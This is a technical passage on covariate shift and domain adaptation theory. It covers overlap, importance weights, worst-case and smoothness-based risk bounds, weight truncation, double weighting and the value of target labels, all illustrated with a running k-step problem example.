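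### When overlap holds but the samples are too small

The constructions above leave some inputs out of the source entirely. Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that learning can be impractical even when the source covers every target input. They assumed covariate shift and a weight ratio of at least 1/2. The weight ratio is the smallest value of P(x)/Q(x) over the target problems, so strict overlap holds with a low limit: the importance weight w(x) is never above 2.

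Let N be the number of possible problems, ε the error the developer will accept, and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, with ε + δ below 1/2. No learner can meet these requirements for every source and target that satisfy the assumptions if the labeled and unlabeled samples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give a version in which the learner considers only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0". One rule labels every target problem correctly, and a single labeled target problem would show which one.

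The square root comes from the same calculation as the birthday problem. Take a million yes-or-no problems, half with answer 1 and half with answer 0, where the learner has no prior information about which are which. The source contains every problem equally often. The target contains either only the problems with answer 1 or only those with answer 0, so each target problem is twice as common there as in the source. The learner can determine the target's answer only if a problem from the unlabeled target sample also appears in the labeled source sample. With 387 problems in each sample, the chance of at least one match is about 14%. For ε = δ = 10%, the formula gives a minimum of about 775 problems in total.

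This becomes a serious obstacle because the number of possible problems usually grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices per step, there are 10ᵏ problems with k steps, and every two extra steps multiply the minimum by ten. The minimum is about 7,700 for eight steps and 775,000 for twelve, even though overlap holds at both lengths.

Overlap thus makes the answers identifiable, but it doesn't ensure that a finite sample is enough to estimate them. With unlimited data, a label for every target problem eventually appears, and Johansson and colleagues cite Ben-David and Urner to show that consistent estimation is then possible. With a finite sample, most target problems have no label, and the learner needs a strong assumption that connects them to the labeled ones. Redko and colleagues report a similar lower bound for problems described by d numbers between 0 and 1, where problems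 with opposite answers must lie at least 1/λ apart. For d = 20, λ = 3 and the same ε and δ, the minimum is still more than 800,000 examples. Urner concludes that reweighting methods in general need unrealistically large training samples.

A good fit to the source can limit the target error. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that the target risk is at most the source risk divided by the weight ratio. With a ratio of 1/2, a model with a true source error of 1% has a target error of at most 2%, and the developer can know this without target data. The example with a million problems is consistent with this bound, because "always 1" and "always 0" are each wrong on half of the source, which makes their bound 100%. To reach a low source error in that example, a learner would have to learn the answers almost one by one.

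### How unlabeled target problems help under overlap

In some settings with overlap, a learner that does not use unlabeled target problems cannot succeed. Redko and colleagues give an example with points at −1, 0 and 1, whose answers are 1, 0 and 1. In the source, each point appears a third of the time. In the target, the point 0 appears half of the time and one of the outer points appears the other half. The learner must return a rule with a single boundary that gives the answer 1 on one side and 0 on the other. No such rule gets all three points right, and without target data the learner cannot determine which outer point the target contains. If its rule gets that point wrong, its error on the target is at least 50%. More source data cannot help, because the source already provides the answers for all three points.

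The restriction to single-boundary rules causes the difficulty. A learner that could return any rule would memorize the three answers and make no mistakes on either target. The restriction can still be realistic, since Ben-David mentions developers who need a classifier that is fast or easy for people to interpret.

Ben-David and Urner also showed how unlabeled target problems can replace many of the labels. In the version for a finite number of possible problems, the learner discards every labeled source problem that does not appear in the unlabeled target sample, then picks the rule that best fits the rest. In the example with a million problems, all the remaining labels have the target's answer, so one is enough. If the class contains a perfect rule for the target, the size of the labeled sample need not depend on N, only on the class of rules, the weight ratio and the required accuracy.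 But the unlabeled sample has to be very large. In the version Redko and colleagues report, the size that guarantees success grows slightly faster than N.

The unlabeled problems help here because they are used to select the labels that matter for the target. When the target consists only of problems with five to eight steps and the labeled problems have at most four, the same procedure discards every label, so the learner has nothing to fit.

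## Worst-case bounds that charge full loss outside the support

A developer with no labels for long problems can still calculate the highest possible target risk. The short problems contribute a known amount, and in the worst case the model gets every long problem wrong. Several bounds in machine learning use this calculation, and economists also use it to study treatment effects.

### Manski's bounds

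Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, worked on a version of the problem in which each person either receives a treatment or does not. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people would have jobs if everyone received training. That share has two parts:

share with jobs = Pr(trained) × job rate of the trained + Pr(untrained) × job rate the untrained would have had with training

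In an example from *Partial Identification*, 63.6% of trained people have jobs. The data don't show what share of untrained people would have jobs if they had been trained, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. If half of the people were trained, the share with jobs after training everyone would be between 31.8% and 81.8%.

The target risk splits in the same way, into the weighted loss on supported problems and α times the average loss on the rest. If M is the largest possible loss, then

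E_P[w(x) r(x)] ≤ R_Q(f) ≤ E_P[w(x) r(x)] + α · M

In the k-step example, the range is 1% to 51%. The easy labels identify the lower limit, and the width is α · M, or 50 percentage points.

Yasenov calls such a range sharp if every value in it is consistent with the data and the assumptions. The range from 1% to 51% is sharp because a model that always doubles gets every long paper problem right and every long circle problem wrong, and the long problems could be any mixture of the two.

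Narrowing the range requires a further assumption. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) gives independence as an example of one strong enough to determine the missing quantity. In the training example, independence would mean that the untrained, if trained, would have had the same 63.6% job rate as the trained. The rescaled estimate of 2% for k-step problems rests on the equivalent assumption that the model errs as often on long problems as on short ones.

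The worst-case bound exists only if the loss has a maximum. Cross-entropy has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct answer approaches zero. A developer can impose one by, for instance, preventing the model from giving any possible answer a probability below 1%. The loss on a long problem is then at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

### Voter disagreement and the term η

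In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016) derived a bound for a collection of models, called voters, that answer yes-or-no questions. The learner gives each voter a weight. The bound applies to the Gibbs risk, the expected error of a voter drawn at random according to these weights. The error of the weighted majority vote is at most twice the Gibbs risk.

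Suppose two voters, drawn independently, answer the same question. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Therefore

Gibbs risk = 1/2 × disagreement + joint error

where the joint error is the probability that both are wrong. A developer can measure disagreement on target problems without any labels. The joint error needs labels, so Germain and colleagues bound it in three steps:

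1. They split the joint error on the target into a supported part, in which each source problem has the weight w(x), and an unsupported part, α · e_U. Here e_U is the joint error on unsupported problems.
2. They use Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, to separate the weights from the errors in the supported part.
3. On the unsupported problems, the joint error equals the Gibbs risk minus half the disagreement. They drop the disagreement and replace the average voter's error with that of the worst voter.

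The third step produces the term η:

η = α × (error rate of the worst voter on unsupported problems)

The full bound, with d_Q for the disagreement on the target and e_P for the joint error on the source, is

Gibbs risk on Q ≤ 1/2 · d_Q + β_t · (e_P)^(1 − 1/t) + η, where β_t = (E_P[w(x)ᵗ])^(1/t)

The developer chooses the number t. As t grows, β_t approaches the largest weight and the exponent approaches 1. Without labels for unsupported problems, nobody can measure the worst voter's error on them, but it is at most 100%, so η is at most α. In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) later describe η as an estimate of the "volume" of the target apart from the source, and say that it has to be small for adaptation to work. They define support for pairs of a problem and its answer, so η would also include problems whose correct answer had changed, which covariate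 shift rules out.

Suppose the k-step problems are yes-or-no questions and all voters are copies of the model with a 2% error rate. The disagreement is then zero and the joint error on the source is 2%. For very large t, the bound is 1/2 × 2% + 50% = 51%, the same as Manski's upper limit. For t = 2, the square root of 2%, about 14%, replaces the 2%, and the bound is 1/2 × 14% + 50% = 57%.

The bound gets worse if the voters disagree on long problems. Suppose two randomly drawn voters give different answers to 30% of long problems but make identical mistakes on short ones. Their disagreement on the whole target is then 15%, and the bound adds half of that, rising from 51% to 58.5%. But one voter in each disagreeing pair is right, so the average error on long problems must lie between 15% and 85%, and the Gibbs risk on the target between 8.5% and 43.5%. The published bound is looser because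 the third step of its proof discards the disagreement on unsupported problems. A learner that minimizes the bound would also favour voters that agree on long problems, whether or not their shared answers are right.

### The support sufficiency divergence

Johansson and colleagues derived a bound for a single model that also covers problems with a low but positive probability in training. It uses a threshold ε > 0 and applies importance weights only where the source probability, or density, reaches the threshold:

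w_ε(x) = Q(x)/P(x) if P(x) ≥ ε, and 1 otherwise

For the other problems, they measure how far the target probability exceeds the source probability. They call the total the support sufficiency divergence:

D_ε = Σ max(Q(x) − P(x), 0), over all x with P(x) < ε

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Their Lemma 1 states that for any loss between 0 and M,

R_Q(f) ≤ E_P[w_ε(x) r(x)] + M · D_ε

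The proof has four lines:

(1) R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) r(x), over P(x) ≥ ε, + Σ Q(x) r(x), over P(x) < ε

(2) = Σ P(x) w_ε(x) r(x), over P(x) ≥ ε, + Σ P(x) r(x), over P(x) < ε, + Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) r(x), over P(x) < ε

(3) = E_P[w_ε(x) r(x)] + Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) r(x), over P(x) < ε

(4) ≤ E_P[w_ε(x) r(x)] + M · D_ε

Line 2 rewrites Q as P · w_ε above the threshold and as P + (Q − P) below it. Because w_ε is 1 below the threshold, the first two sums in line 2 add up to the weighted loss in line 3. Line 4 drops the terms where Q < P, which are never positive, and replaces r(x) with M in the rest.

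In the k-step example, any ε up to 1/4 gives the short problems their usual weight of 1/2, so the weighted loss is 1%. The long problems have P = 0 and Q = 1/8 at each of four lengths, so D_ε is 1/2 and the bound is again 51%. With ε above 1/4, the short problems also fall below the threshold and get a weight of 1, so the weighted loss is the source risk of 2% and the bound rises to 52%. The choice of ε matters more when long problems are rare in training rather than absent.

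The support sufficiency divergence is not symmetric, because it does not penalize a source that is wider than the target. Johansson and colleagues compare it with the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between average kernel features that kernel mean matching is designed to reduce. In their first example, the source covers the whole target, and in their second, it misses part of it. With ε = 0.2, the support sufficiency divergence is 0 in the first example and 0.33 in the second. The maximum mean discrepancy is larger in the first, even though only that example has the overlap that importance weighting needs. Johansson and colleagues also extend their bound to learned representations, which adds a term that nobody can measure without target labels.

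### A bound for labels from coarse rules

Weak supervision trains a model on labels from simple rules, which can be wrong and often do not apply at all. In an example from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), documents containing "incredible" get a positive label, documents containing "horrible" get a negative label, and the rest get none. The unlabeled documents are the unsupported part of the target, and α is their share.

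*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) introduced a method that estimates the accuracy of such rules from how often they agree, without correct labels. The method combines the rules' votes into a probability for each label and trains a model on those probabilities. The error bound has separate terms for the limited training sample, errors in the estimated accuracies, and the gap between the combined probabilities and the true ones.

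The last term is large for documents that no rule covers. If positive and negative documents are equally common and equally likely to be covered, the method gives each label a probability of 1/2, while the true probabilities are 1 and 0. The differences add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is as much as a certain error. Lang and colleagues showed that the whole bound is then at least

(1 − α) · 4u(1 − u) + α

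where u is the error rate of the rules on the documents they cover. With α = 1/2 and u = 2%, this is about 53.9%. It is higher than 51% because it counts nearly four times the rules' error rate on the covered half.

Lang and colleagues object that even random guessing would get half of the uncovered documents right. In their experiment on film reviews, a classifier that used sentence features from a pretrained model misjudged 16% of the uncovered negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones in the worst of five training runs. But they also point out that a model that uses only word counts could rely entirely on "incredible" and "horrible". It would fit every rule-based label and do no better than chance on the other reviews. The labels alone therefore don't guarantee accuracy on uncovered reviews, so Lang and colleagues need assumptions about how a model treats similar texts to derive a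 lower bound.

### Whether full loss is too harsh

Without further assumptions, a worst-case bound for a fixed model must assume full loss on long problems, because some labeling rule fits all the easy labels but makes all of the model's answers to them wrong.

Random guessing does better in the worst case because its expected error doesn't depend on which answers are correct. If each long problem has m possible answers and the model picks one uniformly at random, it is right with probability 1/m, so its expected error is 1 − 1/m. The table shows how the target risk in the k-step example changes if the developer keeps the trained model for short problems and guesses on long ones.

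| Possible answers | Expected error on long problems | Expected target risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 4 | 75% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 50.5% |

The gain is large for yes-or-no questions and almost disappears for questions with many possible answers. The developer also needs a list of answers certain to include the right one.

These figures are averages over the guesses. If a learner tosses a separate coin for each of 1,000 long yes-or-no problems, its error rate will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. The learner that tosses a single coin to choose between paper and circle has an error rate of either 0% or 100%. Under cross-entropy, a model doesn't need a coin because it can give each of the m answers a probability of 1/m. Its loss is then exactly ln m on every long problem, or about 0.69 for yes-or-no questions.

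Guessing is a poor choice if the model would have done well. If a model gets 90% of long yes-or-no problems right, replacing its answers with coin tosses would raise its error rate on them from 10% to 50%. A developer who has no labels for long problems would not see this increase.

### How much of a promise rests on assumptions

If every problem in use is unsupported, then α = 1 and the range runs from 0% to 100% for every model, trained or untrained. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is uninformative in this case and offer an alternative for developers who can assume something about how the loss behaves outside the source.

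For smaller α, the bound shows how much a developer has to assume to make a particular promise. Suppose a developer wants to promise a target risk of at most 5%, and the error rate on supported problems is 2%.

| Unsupported share α | Possible target risk | Highest error on unsupported problems that keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.94% to 4.94% | 100% |
| 10% | 1.8% to 11.8% | 32% |
| 50% | 1% to 51% | 8% |
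| 100% | 0% to 100% | 5% |

The promise holds at α = 3% even if the model gets every unsupported problem wrong, but at α = 50% it holds only if the error on long problems is at most 8%. The developer has to defend the 8% figure with expert labels or with an argument about how the skill carries over.

The same reasoning can give a much narrower range for the difference between two models. When both give the same answer to a problem, they are both right or both wrong, so only problems they answer differently can make their error rates differ. Suppose two models both have a 2% error rate at each short length and give different answers to 10% of the long problems. Each target risk could be anywhere from 1% to 51%, but the two risks can differ by at most 1/2 × 10% = 5 percentage points. A developer can measure this disagreement without labels, even when α = 1.

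Researchers who study treatments can't make this comparison, because nobody is both trained and untrained. In the job example, 25.4% of the untrained have jobs. If half the people were trained, training everyone instead of no one could do anything from lowering the job rate by 30.9 percentage points to raising it by 69.1.

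## Hard problems that are rare in training rather than absent

If the program that selects training problems sometimes miscounts steps, a few long problems get into the training set along with their labels. Let ε be the share of training problems that have five to eight steps, spread evenly over those four lengths. Overlap holds for any ε > 0, so the unsupported mass α drops from 1/2 to 0 and the expected weighted loss equals the target risk again. The remaining difficulty is that a finite sample may contain very few long problems.

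### The effective sample size

| Length | P, per length | Q, per length | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, 2, 3, 4 | (1 − ε)/4 | 1/8 | 1/(2(1 − ε)) |
| k = 5, 6, 7, 8 | ε/4 | 1/8 | 1/(2ε) |

The weights average 1, but their mean square is large when ε is small:

E_P[w²] = (1 − ε) · 1/(4(1 − ε)²) + ε · 1/(4ε²) = 1/(4(1 − ε)) + 1/(4ε) = 0.25/(ε(1 − ε))

The variance of a weighted average grows with the mean squared weight. Dividing the sample size n by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of problems drawn directly from Q that would give an equally precise estimate:

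n / E_P[w²] = 4nε(1 − ε)

With n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the sample contains about 100 long problems with a weight of 50 each and 9,900 short ones with a weight of about 0.5. Its effective size is about 396.

The precision also depends on which problems the model gets wrong. Suppose a model trained on other data fails on 2% of short problems and 30% of long ones, so its target risk is 16%. The weighted estimate then has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A direct sample of 180 target problems would be as precise, because nearly all the weighted loss comes from about 30 wrong answers to long problems. The table gives the figures for this model at other values of ε, with n still at 10,000.

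| ε | Weight of a long problem | Expected long problems | Chance of none | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1,000 | about 0% | 3,600 | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | about 0% | 396 | 2.7 points |
| 0.1% | 500 | 10 | 0.005% | 40 | 8.7 points |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 1 | 37% | 4 | 27 points |
| 0.001% | 50,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4 | 87 points |

In the last row, nine in ten samples contain no long problems and give an estimate of about 1%, the same as when long problems are absent from P. If the sample contains one long problem and the model gets it wrong, the estimate is 501%. The estimate is unbiased because these large values bring the average over many samples up to 16%, but a developer sees only one sample.

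When ε is below about 0.7/n, a sample is more likely than not to contain no long problems. The weights in such a sample average about 1/2, as they do without overlap, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart. Even an outside guarantee that ε is positive helps little until the sample is several times larger than 1/ε.

Even when the sample contains enough long problems, the estimate can be wrong for two other reasons. First, the calculation assumes that P and Q differ only in how often each length occurs. If long problems entered the sample because the step counter mistook them for short ones, they may be unusually simple for their length, and the model's error on them will understate its error on the long problems people submit. The correct weights would have to depend on whatever confused the counter. Second, weighting amplifies errors in the labels for long problems. At ε = 1%, each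 long problem with a wrong label can move the estimate by half a percentage point.

### Guarantees with bounded and unbounded weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far a weighted estimate can be from the target risk. Their simplest bound uses only the largest weight, w_max. For a model fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, the distance is at most

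w_max · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the k-step example with ε = 1% and 95% confidence, this is 68 percentage points. A second bound also uses the mean squared weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target risk exceeds the estimate by at most

2 · w_max · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 · E_P[w²] · ln(1/δ) / n)

This comes to 13 points, so with a weighted estimate of 16%, the target risk would be guaranteed to be at most 29%. The second bound is much tighter because few problems have the largest weight. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the possible deviation that grows with the mean squared weight, so a better proof could not entirely remove the bound's dependence on it.

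Both bounds are useless if the weights have no maximum, but the mean squared weight can still be finite. In the earlier example with no longest length, each extra step halves the probability under P and reduces it by a third under Q. The mean squared weight is then exactly 2, so the effective sample size is n/2. If each step reduced the probability under Q by less than about 29%, the mean squared weight would be infinite.

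When the weights have a finite mean square, Cortes and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every model in a class at once. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error term shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. The constants are large, and for the k-step example with ε = 1%, the error term is above 100% even for a very simple class. The result matters mainly because it shows that a weighted estimate can converge without strict overlap.

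In their example of failure, the source and target overlap everywhere. Each is an even mixture of two round, normally distributed clouds in the plane. One cloud is centred at (0, 0) in both, and the second is centred at (2, 0) in the source and (0, 2) in the target. The correct answer is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside, and the learner chooses among the straight lines that touch the circle. When the source clouds were 0.75 times as wide as the target clouds, weighted learning converged fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. For normal distributions, the mean squared weight is finite only if the source is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target.

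For example, suppose a one-dimensional source and target have the same centre, but the target is ten times as wide. A source sample of size n contains only a few points far from the centre, and the most extreme of them gets a weight of order n^0.99. The learner's choice of model then depends on a handful of points. In another example, the two distributions are equally wide but have very different centres. All the weights in a typical sample are then negligible, so the estimated probabilities of any event and its complement are both close to zero. Rescaling the weights does not help, because the largest one then dominates the sum.

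### Truncating and flattening the weights

A developer can reduce the variance by truncating the weights, which means replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. This biases the estimate, because long problems then count for less than they do in use. The table shows the effect for the model with error rates of 2% and 30% and ε = 1%. The last two columns give the root mean squared error of the estimate, which combines bias and variance.

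| Cap | Average estimate | Error with n = 100 | Error with n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 27 points | 2.7 points |
| 25 | 8.5% | 16 points | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 4% | 13 points | 12 points |

A cap of 10 halves the typical error with 100 problems, but with 10,000 it makes the error more than four times as large as it would be without the cap. The capped estimate is too low on average at both sample sizes, and more data reduces the variance but not this bias. A developer who reports the 4% without mentioning the cap understates the target risk by a factor of four.

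Cortes and colleagues found that capping the weights during training on the two-cloud task made no difference until they capped the largest 1%, which made the results worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they result from poor estimation. In the k-step example, the large weights are correct. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better in their experiment, and training converged faster than with the original weights.

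Flattening reduces all large weights smoothly instead of cutting them off. One version raises w to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every problem counts equally, and at λ = 1 the weights are the usual ones. With ε = 1%, long problems make up 1% of the total training weight at λ = 0, 9% at λ = 1/2 and 50% at λ = 1. Another version replaces w with the relative density ratio, which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q:

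Q(x) / (γQ(x) + (1 − γ)P(x))

This ratio can never exceed 1/γ. With γ = 1/2, the weights of 50 and 0.5 become 1.96 and 0.67.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate the relative ratio from unlabeled source and target inputs, truncate it, and convert it back into w. The truncation matters because the conversion magnifies small errors near the relative ratio's upper limit. With γ = 1/2, an estimate of 1.96 converts to a weight of about 50, while 1.98 converts to 99. They apply these weights to regression with squared loss and obtain near-optimal convergence rates for a certain range of smoothness. The unlabeled sample has to grow polynomially with the labeled one, and E_P[wᵐ] must be finite for some power m above 2. The example with no longest length meets this condition, since its moments are finite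 up to about m = 2.4. The theory assumes that w exists everywhere in the target, so it does not extend to problems that are absent from P.

The best value of λ depends on things a developer doesn't know, such as how wrong the model is and how noisy the labels are. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) therefore fits a linear model for each of several values of λ and averages them, using labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs to choose the proportions. If no linear model is exactly right, the average does as well in the long run as the best fixed mixture of the candidates. If a linear model is exactly right, the proportions shift almost entirely to the fit with λ = 0, which uses no importance weights.

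### When training needs no weights

A model class is well specified if it contains the correct rule. Suppose the correct answer to a problem with k steps is k², and the learner may choose any quadratic formula. The formula k² fits both short and long problems perfectly, so it is the best choice however the problems are weighted. Weighting only makes the fitted formula more sensitive to noise in a few labels.

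Weights do matter if the learner has to use a straight line. The line that best fits k = 1 to 4 is 5k − 5, which predicts 35 for eight steps instead of 64. The best fit for k = 1 to 8 is 9k − 15, which predicts 57. This second line is better on average over the target but worse at one step, where it predicts −6 instead of 1. Weighted training with enough long problems finds the second line, while unweighted training with ε = 1% finds a line close to the first.

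Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extended this distinction to flexible models. They studied kernel ridge regression, which can represent anything from straight lines to irregular curves, depending on the kernel. As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the best approximation the class allows, but which approximation is best depends on the weights. The weights stop mattering only when the class contains the correct function. Gogolashvili and colleagues also found that suitably truncated weights can speed up convergence.

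Large neural networks are closer to well specified because they can represent more functions. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting by class affected a deep network early in training but had little effect once the network separated the training examples. A network that fits every label makes no training errors, so the class weights can no longer reduce errors on one class by allowing more on another.

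Short problems alone can determine a quadratic formula, but a flexible model whose fit could bend anywhere after k = 4 still needs examples with k > 4. Whether or not training used weights, a developer who wants to estimate the target risk still has to count long problems in proportion to their share of the target distribution.

### The threshold bound for rare problems

Truncation understates the risk on rare problems. The bound of Johansson and colleagues avoids this by assigning the maximum loss to most of the target probability on inputs whose training density is below a threshold τ.

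At ε = 1%, each long length has a probability of 0.25% in training. With τ = 0.01, long problems fall below the threshold and short ones stay above it. The bound has two parts:

- **Weighted loss:** short problems keep their usual weights and contribute 1%. Long problems get a weight of 1 and contribute 1% × 30% = 0.3%.
- **Support sufficiency divergence:** the target probability exceeds the training probability by 12.5% − 0.25% at each long length, which adds up to 49%.

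The total is 50.3%, only slightly below the 51% for absent problems. If τ is below 0.0025, the divergence is zero and the bound is the ordinary weighted loss of 16%.

The lower figure is harder to estimate. The weighted loss at τ = 0.01 has a standard error of less than 0.1 points, compared with 2.7 points for ordinary weighting. But with 10,000 labeled problems, ordinary weighting is clearly better, because its upper confidence limit is still far below 50%. If ε were 0.001%, a weighted estimate would be nearly worthless, while the threshold bound would be reliable at about 51%.

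The developer can get a slightly better estimate by treating short and long problems separately. If the model gets 30 of 100 long problems wrong, a 95% confidence interval for its error on them is roughly 21% to 39%. Halving that range and adding the 1% from short problems gives a target risk between about 11.5% and 20.5%. This works because the four long lengths form one group with a known share of Q. When problems differ in hundreds of features, there may be no group with enough examples to estimate its error, and strict overlap becomes hard to satisfy.

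### Weighting both the training and the target problems

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, cap the training weights and compensate by making the model less confident on rare target problems. For a cap C, they use

b(x) = min(w(x), C) for training problems and a(x) = min(C/w(x), 1) for target problems

These weights satisfy a(x)Q(x) = b(x)P(x) at every x, so the weighted training data give unbiased estimates of target averages in which each problem is weighted by a(x). With ε = 1% and C = 10, long problems have b = 10 and a = 1/5. Short problems keep their usual training weight and have a = 1.

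Under the logarithmic loss, the model multiplies its scores by a(x) before turning them into probabilities. A yes-or-no score that gives 98% confidence on a short problem gives only 69% on a long one. The most likely answer stays the same because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues show that capping the weights at the largest weight divided by √D shrinks the error bound as much as a sample D times larger would. If the largest weight is 50, a cap of 10 gives D = 25. Part of this gain comes from estimating something easier, since long problems now count for only a fifth as much. The model also makes less confident predictions on long problems, which is a disadvantage if its answers would have been right.

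If long problems are absent, the largest weight is infinite and this error bound no longer applies. The weights still exist, and a(x) is zero for every long problem, so the model gives each of m possible answers a probability of 1/m. This is also the cautious choice against a worst case.

On five tasks with newsgroup posts, where the training and test posts came from different periods, double weighting had error rates of 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 43% for the other methods. In 16 other comparisons, which used biased sampling to create the shift, it was at most 3 points better than the best alternative and sometimes slightly worse. Double weighting also uses a different kind of classifier, which may account for some of its gains on the newsgroup tasks.

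### Trimming and overlap weights

When hardly anyone in some group went untreated, the few untreated people get very large weights in studies of the treatment's effect. One common response is trimming, which excludes people whose estimated probability of treatment is very close to 0 or 1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers trimming under limited overlap.

A developer can do the same by mixing equal numbers of training and target problems and estimating how likely each problem is to come from the target. At ε = 1%, the probability is 98% for a long problem and 34% for a short one. Excluding problems with probabilities below 10% or above 90% removes all the long ones. The estimated error rate is then 2%, with very little variance, but it applies only to short problems, which are half of those in use.

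Overlap weights reduce the influence of such problems without excluding them. Each training problem is weighted by the probability that a problem like it comes from the target, and each target problem by the probability that a problem like it comes from training. After weighting, both groups have the same distribution, proportional to PQ/(P + Q). Cai and colleagues use this shared distribution to separate the causes of a drop in accuracy. In the example, long problems make up 2.9% of the weighted population, and the model's error rate across that whole population is 2.8%.

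The training weights here are half the relative density ratios with γ = 1/2. A developer who flattens the weights this way and rescales them to average 1 therefore estimates the error rate for this mixed population instead of for Q.

Changing the population can make sense in medicine, because the patients who could plausibly have received either treatment are often the ones doctors want advice about. A developer has less reason to do it, because people will keep submitting long problems whether or not the estimate includes them. A trimmed estimate describes all of the system's answers only if the system declines the problems the developer trimmed.

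### What a few labeled hard problems are worth

At ε = 1%, a developer who wants 100 more labeled long problems has to label about 10,000 more problems from the usual source. Choosing and labeling 100 long problems from the target instead is cheaper as long as one long label costs less than 100 typical ones. Either method doubles the number of long problems for evaluation.

For training, the value of these labels depends on how much the learner can infer from short problems. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare n_P labeled source problems with n_Q labeled target problems, assuming that one rule in the class is the best on both. The excess error of any other rule is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best rule. A transfer exponent ρ is a number for which some constant C makes the following true of every rule in the class:

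(excess error on the target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error on the source)

The smallest such ρ determines how useful the source labels are. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), the best possible excess error on the target is of order

(n_P^(1/ρ) + n_Q)^(−1/(2 − β))

where β, between 0 and 1, is larger when the labels are less noisy. Source labels therefore count as n_P^(1/ρ) target labels, if one ignores constants. Ten thousand source labels are worth 10,000 target labels at ρ = 1, but only 100 at ρ = 2 and 10 at ρ = 4.

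The constants matter in the k-step example. With reliable labels and any fixed ε above zero, ρ = 1 works, because the target error is at most the source error times the largest weight. But C is 50 at ε = 1%, so the 10,000 labels are more realistically about as useful as 10,000/50 = 200 target labels. Two hundred random target problems would contain about 100 long ones, the same number as the training sample. As ε approaches zero, C grows without limit. At ε = 0, no finite ρ works if the class contains two rules that agree on every short problem and differ on every long one. If the class excludes such pairs, ρ can be finite even without overlap.

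Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, reached a similar result for methods such as nearest neighbours, which assume only that similar inputs have similar answers. If part of the target lies outside the source's support, source labels have almost no effect on how fast the target error can fall. This holds even if the learner is given both input distributions exactly, so more unlabeled problems would not help. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning with Linear and One-hidden Layer* (2020) finds that when source and target are very different, the accuracy of linear models and small neural networks depends mainly on the number of target labels.

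Kpotufe and Martinet find that when the weights are bounded, target labels improve the rate of learning only if they far outnumber the source labels. This result is also about rates, so 100 extra labels could still help in a sample that contains only 100 long problems.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that a learner can reach the best possible rate by using only the more informative of the two datasets. But it is hard to tell which one that is, and a comparison on a small validation set from the target may be too noisy. Their solution uses both datasets. The learner keeps the rules whose source error is close to the lowest, then picks the one among those with the lowest error on the labeled target problems.

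One label can be enough to choose between the rule for layers of paper and the rule for regions in a circle. Both rules remain after the first step, and the label on a five-step problem, 31 or 32, determines which one the learner picks. A developer would learn very little from that label about the accuracy of a model that fails on 30% of long problems. The label also has to be correct. If an expert miscounts the regions and writes 32, the learner picks doubling and gets every long circle problem wrong.

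## Bounds that assume error changes smoothly or monotonically with difficulty

The worst-case bound of 51% allows the error rate to jump from 2% at four steps to 100% at five. A developer who can rule out such a jump gets a bound below 51%, but has to specify how fast the error rate can change between similar problems.

### Bounds for a new policy from old records

*Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) derives bounds of this kind for decision rules, or policies. For example, a news site might have records of which visitors clicked on which articles under its old policy and want to know the click rate under a new one. Overlap fails if the new policy would show some visitors articles that the old policy never showed to similar visitors.

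Take a single action, such as showing one particular article. Let μ(x) be its average outcome for visitors with features x, and let b(x) and e(x) be the probabilities that the old and new policies choose it. The action's contribution to the value of the new policy has two parts:

E[e(x) μ(x)] = E[e(x) μ(x); b(x) > 0] + E[e(x) μ(x); b(x) = 0]

The first part covers visitors to whom the old policy sometimes showed the article, so Khan and colleagues can estimate it by importance weighting. For the second part, they assume that μ is Lipschitz, which means that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance:

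|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

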